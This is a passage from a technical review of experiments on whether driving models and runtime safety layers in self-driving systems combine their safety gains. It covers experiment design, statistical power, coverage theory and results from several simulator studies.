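The safeguards prevented 13 incidents with the original decoder, but their effect with the second decoder depends on how many incidents it would have without them, which the ablation didn't measure. If that number were 57, the safeguards would add nothing. If it were 70, the two gains would add up exactly, and if it were 90, the safeguards would prevent 33 incidents, more than twice as many as with the original decoder. The ablation is compatible with all three. Shu and colleagues didn't need this fourth condition because they were trying to win a competition, but without it their results can't show whether the two gains are independent.

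Even when an experiment tests all four conditions, a common way of averaging the results can mislead. Medical researchers often run factorial trials to test two treatments on one group of patients, and compare everyone who received a treatment with everyone who didn't. In the example, this gives an average of 65 crashes for the old model and 32.5 for the better one, a reduction of 32.5. That figure is wrong for every car, because the better model prevents 50 crashes without the layer and 15 with it. Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, therefore ask researchers to state whether they want a treatment's effect with or without the other treatment. For a car that will always have the layer, the relevant reduction is 15.

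### Running the same route four times

Some routes are much harder than others, and this variation can hide the effect of a layer. Experimenters can remove much of the variation by running all four conditions on each route with the same starting position, weather and traffic settings.

In a paired comparison, only the routes where the outcome changes, called discordant pairs, provide information about the difference. Guan and Li's test had 130 among its 1,708 scenes, of which the layer repaired 117 and broke 13. If the layer had no overall effect, these pairs should split roughly evenly, like 130 coin tosses, with a standard deviation of 5.7 around 65. The 117 repairs are about nine standard deviations above that, so chance can't explain them. With pairing, the net reduction of 104 unsafe scenes has a standard error of about 11, compared with 18 if the two versions had driven separate sets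 of scenes with the same totals. Without pairing, the same precision would have taken about 2.7 times as many scenes.

The interaction in counts can also be calculated for each route, by scoring a crash as 1 and a safe drive as 0 and putting the four results into the formula:

| Old model alone | Better model alone | Old model with layer | Better model with layer | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
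| Crash | Crash | Safe | Safe | 0: the layer is enough |
| Crash | Safe | Safe | Safe | +1: either measure is enough |
| Crash | Crash | Crash | Safe | −1: only the combination works |
| Crash | Safe | Safe | Crash | +2: each works, but not together |

The overall interaction is the average over all routes. Totals alone can't distinguish these cases, and the last case deserves an engineer's attention even if it is rare.

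There are two ways to pair runs with and without the layer. Terrosi and colleagues recorded the model's commands on 2,400 simulated trips, then replayed them with the layer connected. They let the layer brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car enough to miss the hazard by luck, which would have counted as a success. This method measures coverage, but as they acknowledge, it can't detect crashes caused by the layer. It also ends each run at the moment of the original crash, so it can't show whether the model copes afterwards. Measuring the safety of the whole vehicle requires the second way, which is to let the layer act throughout the drive, with the traffic responding.

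### Chance in the simulator, in training and in the choice of roads

Pairing works best if identical runs give identical results. Shu and colleagues reran 1,198 scenes and got the same result in every one. Other simulators are less repeatable. In AETHER, 5 to 6 per cent of outcomes changed between identical runs. At that rate, comparing a system with itself on 1,000 routes would produce 50 to 60 discordant pairs, and half of them could be mistaken for crashes that a safety layer had prevented. Experimenters can measure this background rate by running one condition twice, and can average several runs per route if the rate is high.

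Training also involves chance, so networks trained on the same data with different random seeds end up with different weights and can make different mistakes. A safety layer may happen to handle one network's mistakes better than another's. The stage of training matters too. In tests by Terrosi and colleagues, the network crashed more often at the third of five training stages than at the second. Comparing one old network with one new one is enough for a developer who is about to install that new network. Supporting a general claim that better models benefit less from a layer requires several training runs of each model, which Terrosi and colleagues suggest for future work.

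The choice of roads is a third source of chance. Scenes from one recording session often share the same streets, weather and traffic, so ten scenes from one drive provide less information than ten from separate drives. Shu and colleagues, whose 3,625 scenes came from 21 sessions, accounted for this by bootstrapping whole sessions. They drew sessions at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculated the difference between the two systems, repeating this 10,000 times. The measured gain in mean score was 0.021, and the middle 95 per cent of the recalculated differences ran from 0.010 to 0.028. With only 21 sessions, this interval is approximate. An experiment on interaction can use the same method if every draw keeps each session's results from all four conditions together.

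### Tuning on other routes

A layer's designers usually adjust its thresholds after watching it fail. If they then test it on the same routes, they overestimate its benefit. For example, Shu and colleagues added six small refinements after studying individual incidents. These removed 10 incidents from the scenes they were based on, but none of the 25 incidents on 1,791 other scenes.

Choosing between versions on the validation scenes can mislead in the same way. Shu and colleagues had used those scenes to select some components, and the full system drove further per incident on them than an earlier version did, at 1.86 kilometres against 1.43. On the competition's hidden test, the order reversed, and the full system drove 2.28 kilometres per incident while the earlier version drove 3.55. Incidents were rare enough that chance may also have contributed.

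If the designers tuned the layer around the old model, some of the coverage it loses on the better model may come from thresholds that no longer fit. Leaving the layer unchanged shows the effect of replacing only the model. Retuning it for each model, with equal effort and on separate routes, shows what the two measures can achieve together. Retuning the layer for only one of the models biases the result.

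### How many runs?

Walter and Belo (2023), in *Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials*, give the standard formula for comparing two rates. With the usual 5 per cent chance of a false positive and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of unpaired runs needed in each condition is

n = [1.96 √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² / (p − q)²

where p and q are the two crash rates and m is their average. Detecting a fall from 15 to 10 per cent takes about 690 runs per condition, or nearly 1,400 in total.

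An interaction is harder to detect than the effect of one layer because its estimate combines the random errors of four measurements instead of two. At similar crash rates, detecting an interaction of five percentage points therefore takes about twice as many runs per cell as detecting a single layer's effect of that size, or 5,500 runs across the four cells. Real interactions are often smaller than the effects they modify. According to a calculation on Data Colada, a blog on research methods, an experiment needs four times as many subjects per cell as a simple test of one factor's effect if the other factor reduces that effect by 70 per cent. The figure in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) refers to the total sample. An interaction estimate has twice the standard error of a main effect estimated from the same data, so an interaction half as large as the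 main effect needs 4², or 16, times as much data.

The layer also makes improvements in the model harder to measure, because it leaves fewer crashes to count. Showing that a better model halves the crash rate takes about 435 runs per condition without the layer, where the rate falls from 10 to 5 per cent, and about 1,530 with it, where the rate falls from 3 to 1.5 per cent. Walter and Belo show that this loss of statistical power is general when each of two treatments has the same proportional effect with or without the other.

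Testing the layer on each model separately and comparing which results are statistically significant doesn't show whether the gains add up. On 200 routes, a layer with constant coverage would cut the old model's crashes from 20 to 6, which is unlikely to be chance, and the better model's from 10 to 3, which is borderline. The evidence for the second reduction is weaker only because there were fewer crashes. Data Colada lists this mistake among the reasons why so many small studies appear to find interactions.

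Pairing reduces the number of runs the experiment needs. In the running example, the fourth cell has 15 crashes. If the four conditions used 1,000 separate routes each, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio would run from about 0.5 to 2. For a layer with 70 per cent coverage on the old model, that corresponds to coverage of 40 to 85 per cent on the better one, so the experiment couldn't comfortably rule out the break-even point. With paired, repeatable runs and a layer that causes no crashes, the experimenter knows which 50 routes the better model crashed on and that the layer prevented crashes on 35 of them. The interval for coverage is then about 57 to 83 per cent.

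The precision of a coverage estimate depends on how many crashes the model has without the layer. By the same formula, detecting a fall in coverage from 70 to 50 per cent takes about 93 such crashes from each model. If the better model crashes on 5 per cent of routes, it has to drive about 1,900 routes to produce that many. Bench2Drive's 220 routes would produce only about 11 crashes.

Finally, the true crash rate may be above zero even if no crashes occur in testing. If the true rate is p, the chance of no crashes in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper limit for p of about 3/n, at 95% confidence. The rate could therefore be as high as 3 per 1,000 after 1,000 runs without a crash, or nearly 14 per 1,000 after 220, which is close to the 15 expected under constant coverage in the example. Repeats of the same route don't count as independent runs.

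### A protocol

The following experiment would test whether the gains from a better model and a safety layer combine as they would if coverage were constant. It assumes crash rates like those in the example.

1. State the question before the first run. The main measure is the difference in coverage between the two models, and the second is the comparison between the old and better models when both have the layer. Kahan and colleagues advise against designing one trial both to test two treatments cheaply and to measure their interaction, because the sample sizes differ so much.
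2. Train each model at least three times with different seeds, and freeze the weights. Tune the layer on routes from other towns or recording sessions, then freeze it too. Give it only the sensor data that a real car would have.
3. Run both models without the layer on about 200 routes that won't appear in the final test. Use the crash rates to choose a number of routes that should produce at least 100 crashes from each model. At a rate of 5 per cent this means 2,000 routes.
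4. Run all four conditions on every route with the same starting state and traffic settings, in traffic that reacts to the car. This takes 8,000 runs for each pair of trained models, or 24,000 for three pairs. At a minute each, that is 400 hours of simulated driving, which can run in parallel.
5. Run one condition twice on a few hundred routes to measure how often results change by chance.
6. Record every crash by type and impact speed, including those that the layer causes, and count stalls separately. A layer that leaves the car standing in the road would otherwise appear to have perfect coverage.
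7. Publish the four crash rates, the coverage on each model, the crashes caused by the layer, and the interaction in both counts and ratios. Calculate the intervals by resampling whole towns or recording sessions with all four conditions together, and show each pair of trained models separately.
8. Compare the interval for coverage on the better model with two values: the coverage on the old model and the break-even point. If the interval includes both, the experiment is too small to tell whether the better model makes the vehicle safer.

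The experimenter has to repeat the test whenever the model changes. Terrosi and colleagues point out that this is much more work than testing the model and the layer separately. A developer who only wants to know whether the new vehicle is safer than the current one can test just the two versions with the layer. Showing that both measures contribute takes far more testing. In the medical simulations of *Sample size requirements for separating out the effects of combination treatments*, showing this took about eight times the sample needed to show that the combination worked.

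## Does a better driving model leave less for the layer to do?

A better driving model causes fewer crashes, so a safety layer has fewer to prevent. It is unclear whether the layer still prevents the same share of the crashes that remain. In a 2022 simulation built to test this, the share fell from 76 per cent with the older model to 57 per cent with the better one, and the better model crashed slightly more often than the older one when both had the layer. A 2026 comparison of three driving models is more encouraging, because the strongest model still did best when all three had the layer. The layer removed 35 per cent of the strongest model's failed routes, compared with about 55 per cent for the two weaker models.

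### One driver at five stages of training

Terrosi and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train one network to drive in CARLA and saved its weights at five stages, which they call C1 to C5. They paired each version with the same braking monitor, which has no learned parts. The monitor compares two consecutive lidar scans to track objects and estimate how fast the car is closing on them. If the gap to an object ahead is shorter than the braking distance, the monitor brakes hard. The network didn't use the lidar, so it and the monitor had separate sensors.

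Each version drove 150 routes at four traffic levels with four random seeds each, for a total of 2,400 trips. A trip ended at the first crash or at the destination. In the replays, the monitor could brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash.

Early in training, between C1 and C2, the network's crash rate in default traffic fell from 0.95 to 0.50 per kilometre. Coverage stayed at 76 per cent, so the crash rate with the monitor also nearly halved. Without the monitor, C3 and C4 both did worse than C2. A developer who tested only the network would have kept C2 until C5 was available, then switched to C5.

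| Traffic | Crashes per km without monitor, C2 → C5 | Coverage, C2 → C5 | Crashes per km with monitor, C2 → C5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

That switch would have made the car less safe at every traffic level. The worst case was with twice as many vehicles, where C5 crashed 26 per cent less often than C2 when neither had the monitor, but 18 per cent more often when both did.

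Splitting the crashes into those the monitor prevented and those it missed makes the cause clearer. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) calls the difference in safety between the model with and without its monitor the safety gain, and the danger that remains compared with an ideal model the residual hazard. In default traffic, the safety gain fell from 0.38 crashes per kilometre with C2 to 0.165 with C5. Assuming an ideal model never crashes, the residual hazard went from 0.120 to 0.125. All of the improvement from C2 to C5 was therefore in crashes that the monitor would have prevented anyway.

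The monitor and the roads were the same for both versions, so C5's remaining crashes must have been harder for the monitor to prevent. Terrosi and colleagues don't report what kinds of crashes these were. C5 may have made new mistakes, or it may have driven parts of the trips that C2 never reached because C2 had already crashed.

The fall in coverage is too large to be chance, but the reversal is less certain. Each traffic level had 600 trips per version. If the trips were independent, the standard error of the change in the monitored crash rate would be at least 10 percentage points at any one level, even if every trip had ended in a crash. The 4 per cent rise in default traffic could therefore easily be chance, and the 18 per cent rise is under two standard errors. Averaged over the four levels, the rate rose by 13 per cent, from 0.154 to 0.174, which is at most a little over two standard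 errors.

### What the replay left out

Even C5 crashed about once every 3.5 kilometres. A model that crashes this often makes crude mistakes, and a mature model's mistakes may be very different. Terrosi and colleagues present their numbers only as proof that the effect can occur, and say the experiment doesn't show whether it is common or rare in real cars. They also trained the network only once. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with a mature driving model.

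The two-second window also affects the result. At the simulated car's top speed of 50 kilometres per hour, a stationary obstacle is about 28 metres away two seconds before impact, and a car braking at 6 metres per second squared stops in about 16 metres. Two seconds is therefore enough for a simple obstacle ahead. But a monitor that could slow the car at the first sign of danger might have prevented some of the crashes that this one missed, and perhaps more of C5's than C2's.

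Outside the window, the monitor's alarms had no effect, so the monitor could only help in this experiment. It raised an alarm in 0.4 to 1 per cent of time steps, depending on the version and the traffic. At ten steps a second, 0.5 per cent is an alarm every 20 seconds on average, and in a real car each one could mean braking hard with someone behind. False alarms were slightly rarer with C5 than with C2, so counting the crashes they cause might have narrowed the gap between the two. Terrosi and colleagues mention a risk in the other direction, that a better driver may learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake partway through.

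### Why a layer has no coverage of its own

The theory behind this result is older than end-to-end driving. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, studied systems in which one program does the work and another checks it. For any particular situation and any particular wrong output, a given checker either catches the error or misses it. Coverage is an average of these hits and misses, and the program being checked determines how much each one counts:

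coverage = Σ(q × f × c) / Σ(q × f)

Here q is how often a type of situation occurs, f is how often the model fails in it, and c is the share of those failures that the layer catches. Replacing the model changes f. It can also change c, because the new model may fail in different ways, and the layer may catch one wrong path through a junction but miss another.

Suppose a car meets two hazards equally often, a stopped vehicle ahead and a vehicle crossing from the side. The layer catches 90 per cent of the model's failures with stopped vehicles and 30 per cent of those with crossing vehicles. The table compares an old model with three possible replacements, each of which fails in 2 per cent of situations overall.

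| Model | Fails with stopped vehicles | Fails with crossing vehicles | Fails overall | Coverage | Crashes with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 8% | 2% | 5% | 78% | 1.1% |
| Replacement A | 2% | 2% | 2% | 60% | 0.8% |
| Replacement B | 1% | 3% | 2% | 45% | 1.1% |
| Replacement C | 0% | 4% | 2% | 30% | 1.4% |

The replacements look the same in a test without the layer. With the layer, A makes the car safer, B has no effect on safety and C makes the car more dangerous.

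Popov and Strigini also warn against a tempting shortcut, which is to measure coverage separately for each type of situation, average the results by how often each type occurs, and multiply. In the example that average is 60 per cent for every model, so the shortcut predicts crashes in 5 × 0.4 = 2 per cent of situations for the old model, nearly twice the true figure. The correct formula has another term:

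crashes with layer = average f × (1 − average c) − covariance of f and c

The covariance is positive when the model fails most where the layer is strongest. For the old model it is 0.9 percentage points, which lowers the shortcut's 2 per cent to a true figure of 1.1. For Replacement B it is −0.3 points, which raises the shortcut's 0.8 per cent to 1.1 as well. An engineer who doesn't know the sign of the covariance can't even treat the shortcut's result as an upper limit.

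A new driving model is guaranteed not to make the combination worse only if it fixes some of the old model's failures without adding new ones. Replacement A meets this condition if its failures are a subset of the old model's. B and C do not, because both get worse at handling crossing vehicles. Retraining a neural network rarely meets the condition. When Guan and Li retrained their driving model on scenes it had failed, it fixed 111 of them but failed 593 others that it had previously passed.

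This weakens one argument for a safety layer, which is that engineers don't have to verify it again when the model changes. A proof that the layer follows its specification still holds with a new model, but engineers have to measure again how many crashes the layer prevents, unless it catches every possible failure.

A safety layer's results with a deliberately poor driving model may not carry over to a better one. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) tested an undertrained policy in four simulated traffic scenarios. The policy averaged between 7 and 28.6 collisions without a barrier-function filter and had none with it. This is good evidence that the filter handles crude steering errors near road boundaries. A well-trained model makes few of those errors, so the test provides little evidence of how many of that model's crashes the filter would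 prevent.

Popov and Strigini give an example where artificial faults are a fair test. Engineers can expose a computer to intense radiation to test how well it copes with cosmic rays, because stronger radiation of the same type produces more of the same faults. But stopping a network's training early changes the mix of its mistakes as well as their number.

### Three driving models with AutoAgent0

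Liu and colleagues came closest to a modern test when they put AutoAgent0, their layer that can brake and propose manoeuvres, around three frozen models on Fail2Drive. The layer raised the harmonic mean of Driving Score and Success Rate by 31.3 points for UniAD, 17.0 for SparseDriveV2 and 3.7 for BridgeDrive. On this measure, it seems about eight times as useful to the weakest model as to the strongest.

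Most of that difference comes from the scale. BridgeDrive scored 85.8 alone, so it had only 14.2 points left to gain. Failed routes are a fairer basis for comparison:

| Driving model | Failed routes, alone | Failed routes, with layer | Share removed, all routes | Share removed, familiar routes | Share removed, altered routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 68.0% | 31.0% | 54% | 51% | 57% |
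| SparseDriveV2 | 36.6% | 16.6% | 55% | 45% | 60% |
| BridgeDrive | 15.0% | 9.7% | 35% | 6% | 41% |

These shares are a less precise measure than coverage, because a route can fail from a stall or a run red light as well as a crash, and because the figures subtract any routes that the layer caused to fail.

Replacing UniAD with SparseDriveV2 cuts failures by 46 per cent with or without the layer, as expected if coverage is constant. Replacing SparseDriveV2 with BridgeDrive cuts them by 59 per cent without the layer and by 42 per cent with it, a smaller but still large improvement. The ranking doesn't reverse as it did between C2 and C5.

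The drop from 55 to 35 per cent is only weak evidence that the layer works less well on a stronger model. On familiar routes, BridgeDrive failed in about 15 of 300 runs alone and 14 with the layer, so the 6 per cent in the table is a single run. Over all 600 runs per model, the difference between SparseDriveV2 and BridgeDrive is about 1.9 standard errors if the runs are treated as independent, which they aren't because each route was driven three times.

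### The layer's eyes came from the strongest model

Regardless of how well it drives, BridgeDrive can also be expected to gain less because the layer gives it little new information. AutoAgent0 checks plans against a list of objects from BridgeDrive's detector, to which Liu and colleagues added modules for pedestrians and static obstacles. UniAD and SparseDriveV2 use only cameras, so for them the layer adds lidar, radar and the perception of a stronger model. BridgeDrive already has lidar and its own detector, so most of what the layer adds comes from the new modules.

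This layer works much better with more accurate perception. When Liu and colleagues gave it exact object positions from the simulator, without changing the driving model, SparseDriveV2's success rate rose to 90.3 per cent and the share of failed routes removed rose from 55 to 73 per cent. A fair comparison of the three models would use a detector that none of them contains.

The layer's settings differed between the models too. It checked only the end of each plan against the road map for SparseDriveV2, but did not have this restriction for UniAD. BridgeDrive's version kept an extra metre of sideways clearance from stationary vehicles. The team used SparseDriveV2 to compare pass marks for plans, then applied the best one to all three models. Any of these choices could have shifted the shares by a few points.

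Another layer, ROSE-Drive, removed 76 per cent of BridgeDrive's failures on Fail2Drive's altered routes, compared with AutoAgent0's 41 per cent. ROSE-Drive's baseline came from published results, so the exact figure is doubtful, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a layer could prevent many of BridgeDrive's remaining failures, and that AutoAgent0 in particular was poorly suited to preventing them.

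### A second comparison without BridgeDrive

Liu and colleagues also tested three models, none of them BridgeDrive, on NavSafe-∞, the benchmark with photorealistic images. The layer again used BridgeDrive's perception, but without the added modules. With the layer, failures fell from 72.3 to 39.5 per cent of runs for LTF, a camera-only relative of TransFuser. They fell from 79.0 to 47.7 per cent for DiffusionDrive, which plans by removing noise from rough candidates, and from 51.2 to 36.4 per cent for SparseDriveV2.

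The layer therefore removed 45, 40 and 29 per cent of the failures, and the strongest model again gained least. A shared detector can't explain the difference here. The gap between LTF and SparseDriveV2 is about 3.6 standard errors if all 840 runs per model count as independent, and about 2 if the three repeats of each scenario add no information. This is better evidence of falling coverage than the Fail2Drive result, although DiffusionDrive, the weakest model, did not gain the most.

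The layer's benefit varied by type of scenario, which suggests how a model's mix of failures could produce such differences. On Fail2Drive, the layer raised SparseDriveV2's success rate by 40 percentage points in scenarios that called for a change of behaviour, such as passing or waiting out a blockage. The gain was 23 points where the car had to stop for something unfamiliar, such as an animal. It was 18 points where the car had to steer around an unfamiliar obstacle, because the layer often prevented the collision but then found no path that fitted the tight space. A fourth group, which tests robustness, showed no gain. If a stronger model had already learned to pass blockages, its remaining failures would mostly be in scenarios where this layer helps less.

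### When a better model makes the layer more effective

A better model can also increase a layer's coverage, because many layers depend on the model for part of their work. For example, a layer that brakes and then hands back control needs a model that can continue driving from there.

Guan and Li's design makes this dependence explicit, because the layer acts only if it can return the car to a state that the model can handle. Suppose a car has drifted three metres from the centre of its lane, and a correction can bring it back to two metres but no closer. If the model can drive safely only from within one metre, the layer cannot save the car. If a better model can drive safely from two metres, the same drift becomes recoverable. Improving the model therefore reduces the number of dangerous states and gives the layer more states to which it can return the car.

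A better driving model could increase or reduce the coverage of the guard that Patiño Idarraga and colleagues built, depending on what had improved. The guard reads the model's own detections and planned path, so sharper perception in a new model would improve the guard with no extra work. If the new model instead detected the same objects but responded to them better, it would avoid the crashes in which the old model detected a hazard and drove on, which are the ones the guard is best at preventing. A larger share of the remaining crashes would then involve objects that the model missed, and the guard would miss them too unless its separate radar channel picked them up.

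*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (2026) reports that its layer reduced collisions for VAD, UniAD and DriveTransformer, using the same parameters for all three. With VAD, collisions over 220 routes fell from 117 to 97. The car also drove about a fifth further, so collisions per kilometre fell proportionally more, from 8.19 to 5.62. The paper calls the results across models preliminary evidence that the method transfers. Even if a layer reduces collisions on every model, it may prevent a smaller share of them on the better ones.

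## Does safety training add to what a runtime layer achieves?

Safety training helps most where it prevents failures that the runtime layer can't detect, and it adds little if the layer already prevents nearly all failures. In one driving system, retraining part of the planner removed 46 incidents after basic runtime rules had removed 13. In a simpler navigation test, safety training cut the failure rate from 61 to 7 per cent without a runtime filter, but only from 1.2 to 1.0 per cent with one. A model trained with the layer already in place may also never learn to avoid hazards that the layer always handles.

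### Road edges that the layer can't detect

GuardLTF, the AlpaSim competition entry by Shu and colleagues with the incomplete ablation discussed earlier, uses a frozen planner called LTF. Every half second, LTF receives two front-camera images, the car's speed and the route, and outputs a path and a rough map of the surroundings.

Most of LTF's failures are shallow road exits, in which the path crosses the road edge by a few decimetres where LTF's own map still shows road. A runtime rule that keeps the path on the mapped road can't correct an error that the map doesn't show. When Shu and colleagues tried such a rule, it acted in only 27 of 113 road exits.

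They therefore trained the planner to leave a margin. They copied LTF's trajectory decoder and fine-tuned the copy with a penalty for each point on the planned path:

penalty = max(0, 0.15 − d)

Here d is the distance in metres from the car's outline to the road edge, negative if the car is over the edge. A path 5 centimetres inside the edge has a penalty of 0.10, and one 5 centimetres outside has a penalty of 0.20. Other terms keep the path's length and end point close to LTF's. The distances come from an accurate map, which the system needs only during training.

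A rule-based decision layer chooses between the two decoders while the car is moving. It also stops the car behind slower vehicles and holds a stationary car until the vehicle ahead pulls away.

### Fewer incidents, then more progress

Each test scene lasts five seconds. The score is zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays more than four metres to the side of the human driver's path. Otherwise it depends on progress, with full marks for covering 80 per cent of the human's distance. These are the results on the 3,625 validation scenes as Shu and colleagues added each part:

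| Latest addition | At-fault collisions | Road exits | All incidents | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (LTF alone) | 11 | 92 | 103 | 0.936 |
| Basic safeguards | 10 | 80 | 90 | 0.924 |
| Road-edge decoder, first version | 7 | 50 | 57 | 0.933 |
| Rules for following and braking | 7 | 51 | 58 | 0.934 |
| Rules for moving off | 7 | 51 | 58 | 0.953 |
| Road-edge decoder, final version | 7 | 38 | 45 | 0.957 |

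The two versions of the decoder account for most of the fall in incidents, and nearly all the incidents they removed were road exits. The first version came with six small rule changes, which may have removed a few of the 33 incidents attributed to it. The rules for moving off removed no incidents but produced more than half of the rise in score from 0.924 to 0.957.

The score fell at first because the basic safeguards held the car still while the human driver in the recording set off. In one set of scenes from Las Vegas, LTF by itself planned to set off before the human did in 180 of 201 starts from rest. The safeguards prevented this, but in many scenes the car never moved.

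The later rules let a held car creep forward by up to 3.5 metres if a small extra detector detects at least 8 metres of free road. Over 541 standing starts, this raised the mean score from 0.539 to 0.686 and did not lower the score for any start. It also reduced the number of scenes in which the replayed car behind ran into the held car from 76 to 39. The table omits these rear-end crashes because it counts only collisions that are the self-driving car's fault.

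### Training that needed a rule, and a rule that training replaced

Neither the ablation nor the appendix includes a test of the road-edge decoder without the basic safeguards, so how the two interact remains unknown. The appendix does report what happened when Shu and colleagues removed the rules that limit when the decoder is used.

Moving a path away from the kerb can move it towards a vehicle in the next lane. An earlier version of the decoder, used without limits, raised at-fault collisions from 5 to 9 over 1,198 scenes. In a test of 4,188 scenes, the first version had 19 collisions when its only limit was a rule about vehicles close to the path. With two more limits it had 11, compared with 10 without the decoder. Training reduced one kind of failure but increased collisions, and runtime rules removed most of that increase.

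For the final version, however, Shu and colleagues added a penalty for passing within half a metre of other road users and trained on 11,114 of the system's own simulated drives. They could then drop one of the limits, which reduced incidents from 48 to 45 with no extra collisions.

### Ten incidents or six

On the competition's hidden test, the full system drove 2.28 kilometres per incident, compared with 3.55 for a version with the first decoder and fewer rules. Both figures are based on very few incidents. The frozen planner with only the basic safeguards drove 1.96 kilometres per incident, and LTF alone drove 0.83. If the 1,000 hidden scenes are about as long as the validation scenes, they cover roughly 23 kilometres, which implies about 28 incidents for LTF alone, 12 with the safeguards, 6 with the simpler version and 10 with the full system.

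The drop from 28 to 12 is good evidence that the basic rules work. The differences between 12, 6 and 10 are small enough to be due to chance, so the hidden test can't show whether the trained decoder adds anything. The team won the competition with a lighter version that had no second decoder.

The case for the decoder therefore depends on the larger local tests. Over 7,521 development scenes, the decoder's first version reduced road exits from 146 to 82. Results hardly changed in scenes where it never planned the path, as expected if the decoder caused the reduction. There is weaker evidence that the final version improves on the first. On 1,214 scenes from recordings that neither had trained on, the final version had 16 incidents, compared with 12 for the first.

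### DriveSafer has no ablation

Sural and Rajkumar (2026), in *DriveSafer*, also changed a planner's training and added a runtime check. They started from DiffusionDrive and added training penalties for leaving the road, coming too close to other road users and moving jerkily. At runtime, the system makes small variations of the planner's top-ranked path, changing its heading and speed by 5 per cent or shifting it sideways by less than a metre. It adds the second- and third-ranked paths, scores them all against a map and the predicted movements of other road users, and follows the safest.

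On NAVSIM's 12,146 test scenes, the number scoring zero fell from 653 to 340, almost entirely because the car left the drivable area less often. Scenes in which it did so always score zero, and their number fell from 448 to 154. Zeros with other causes, mainly collisions, fell only from 205 to 186.

Sural and Rajkumar didn't test the training and the runtime check separately, so it's unclear from their results how much each contributed. The runtime check is more likely to have caused most of the improvement, partly because it uses a detailed map that DiffusionDrive doesn't receive. The other reason is that the published training penalty for leaving the road only counts how many planned points are off it, so a point 10 centimetres over the edge is penalised as much as one 3 metres over. Unless the code blurs the edge of the map, moving a point closer to the road doesn't reduce the penalty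 until the point is back on the road. GuardLTF's penalty avoids this problem because it grows with distance from the road.

Some planners have a built-in safety check, so there is no separate layer to add or remove. *SafeDrive* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that estimates the chance that each candidate path avoids each nearby road user at each moment, and uses these estimates to choose a path. The planner had 61 collisions in the same 12,146 scenes. The check is a trained part of the planner, so it shares any errors in the planner's perception.

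### Interventions as training data

A layer's corrections can become training data. Zhou and colleagues use them this way in a method they call policy repair. The model drives with a safety controller that can override it, and they train the model on the resulting safe drives. They repeat the process until the controller no longer intervenes.

This simple version can teach the model the controller's unwanted behavior, such as braking far more than necessary. Zhou and colleagues therefore added a second stage, which searches for safe drives as close as possible to what the original model would have done and trains the model on those instead.

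They tested both versions in CARLA on a roundabout with a patch of ice. The original model, a small network, steered well on a dry road, but on the ice the car slid out of its lane and did not return to it.

| System on the icy roundabout | Lowest speed | Average distance from lane centre |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 5.2 m/s | 1.7 m |
| Original model with safety controller | 1.2 m/s | 0.81 m |
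| Simple repair | 2.4 m/s | 1.1 m |
| Repair with minimal change | 5.2 m/s | 0.63 m |

Both repaired models returned to the lane without the controller, so they also avoided its delay. The controller took 0.39 seconds to find a correction, but the car needed a new command every 0.03 seconds.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the ice, the model with the simple repair cut across the inside of its lane, probably because it had learned to steer inwards at that spot. The other repaired model stayed in the lane. Guan and Li's retrained model had the same problem on a larger scale, failing hundreds of scenes it had previously passed. Zhou and colleagues' test was also very small. It used one roundabout, and the repaired models met the ice exactly where they had trained on it.

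### Corrections that come too late

More recent work applies the idea to end-to-end models. In *TakeAD* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a rule-based expert with perfect information monitors a model driving in simulation. The expert takes over for two seconds if it predicts a collision or if its steering differs too much from the model's. The model first learns to imitate these corrections, then to prefer the expert's choice to its own. Its Driving Score on Bench2Drive was 12.5 per cent above the previous best, but *TakeAD* also added a new output for direct pedal and steering commands, so the takeovers may explain only part of the gain. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) also rebuilds the scene around each takeover so that the model can train there by reinforcement learning.

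Human takeovers are less reliable as training examples. In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 11,162 of them from production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Some drivers took over when the model's plan was fine, and others reacted late. A model that imitates these recordings may learn to abandon good manoeuvres or to wait too long before correcting bad ones.

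Ren and colleagues therefore created alternatives to the recorded driving in the seconds before each takeover. Some moved the driver's correction earlier in half-second steps, and others varied the model's own plans. A separate network scored the alternatives, and one replaced the recording as the training target only if it scored clearly higher. In reconstructed real scenes, the retrained model failed in 18.4 per cent of cases, compared with 29.1 per cent before retraining and 24.7 per cent after plain imitation of the takeovers.

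A runtime layer's interventions can have both of these flaws. A layer designed to interfere as little as possible acts at the last safe moment. In the stationary truck example, it let the car hold its speed until only full braking could stop it in time. A model trained on such corrections would learn to approach without slowing and then brake hard, and one trained on false alarms would learn to brake unnecessarily. Developers who want to train on a layer's interventions need a way to move the useful ones earlier and discard the rest.

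### Learning to drive behind a filter

Policy repair trains the model to output the layer's command. In reinforcement learning, the model instead learns from what happens after it acts. If a filter corrects every dangerous command before it takes effect, the car rarely crashes, and the model may never learn to avoid crashing.

*ShieldNN* (2020) describes a test of this in CARLA. A network learned to drive along a curved road with stationary pedestrians, either with or without a filter that corrected its steering. Each version then drove 200 times with the filter on and 200 times with it off.

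| Training | Runs that hit a pedestrian, filter off | Runs that hit a pedestrian, filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Without the filter | 8.5% | 0% |
| With the filter | 44% | 0% |

The two networks look equally safe with the filter on, since neither hit any pedestrians, but with it off, the network that had trained behind the filter hit them about five times as often as the other. When the experimenters moved the pedestrians slightly from their training positions, the two collision rates were 34 and 60 per cent with the filter off and still zero with it on.

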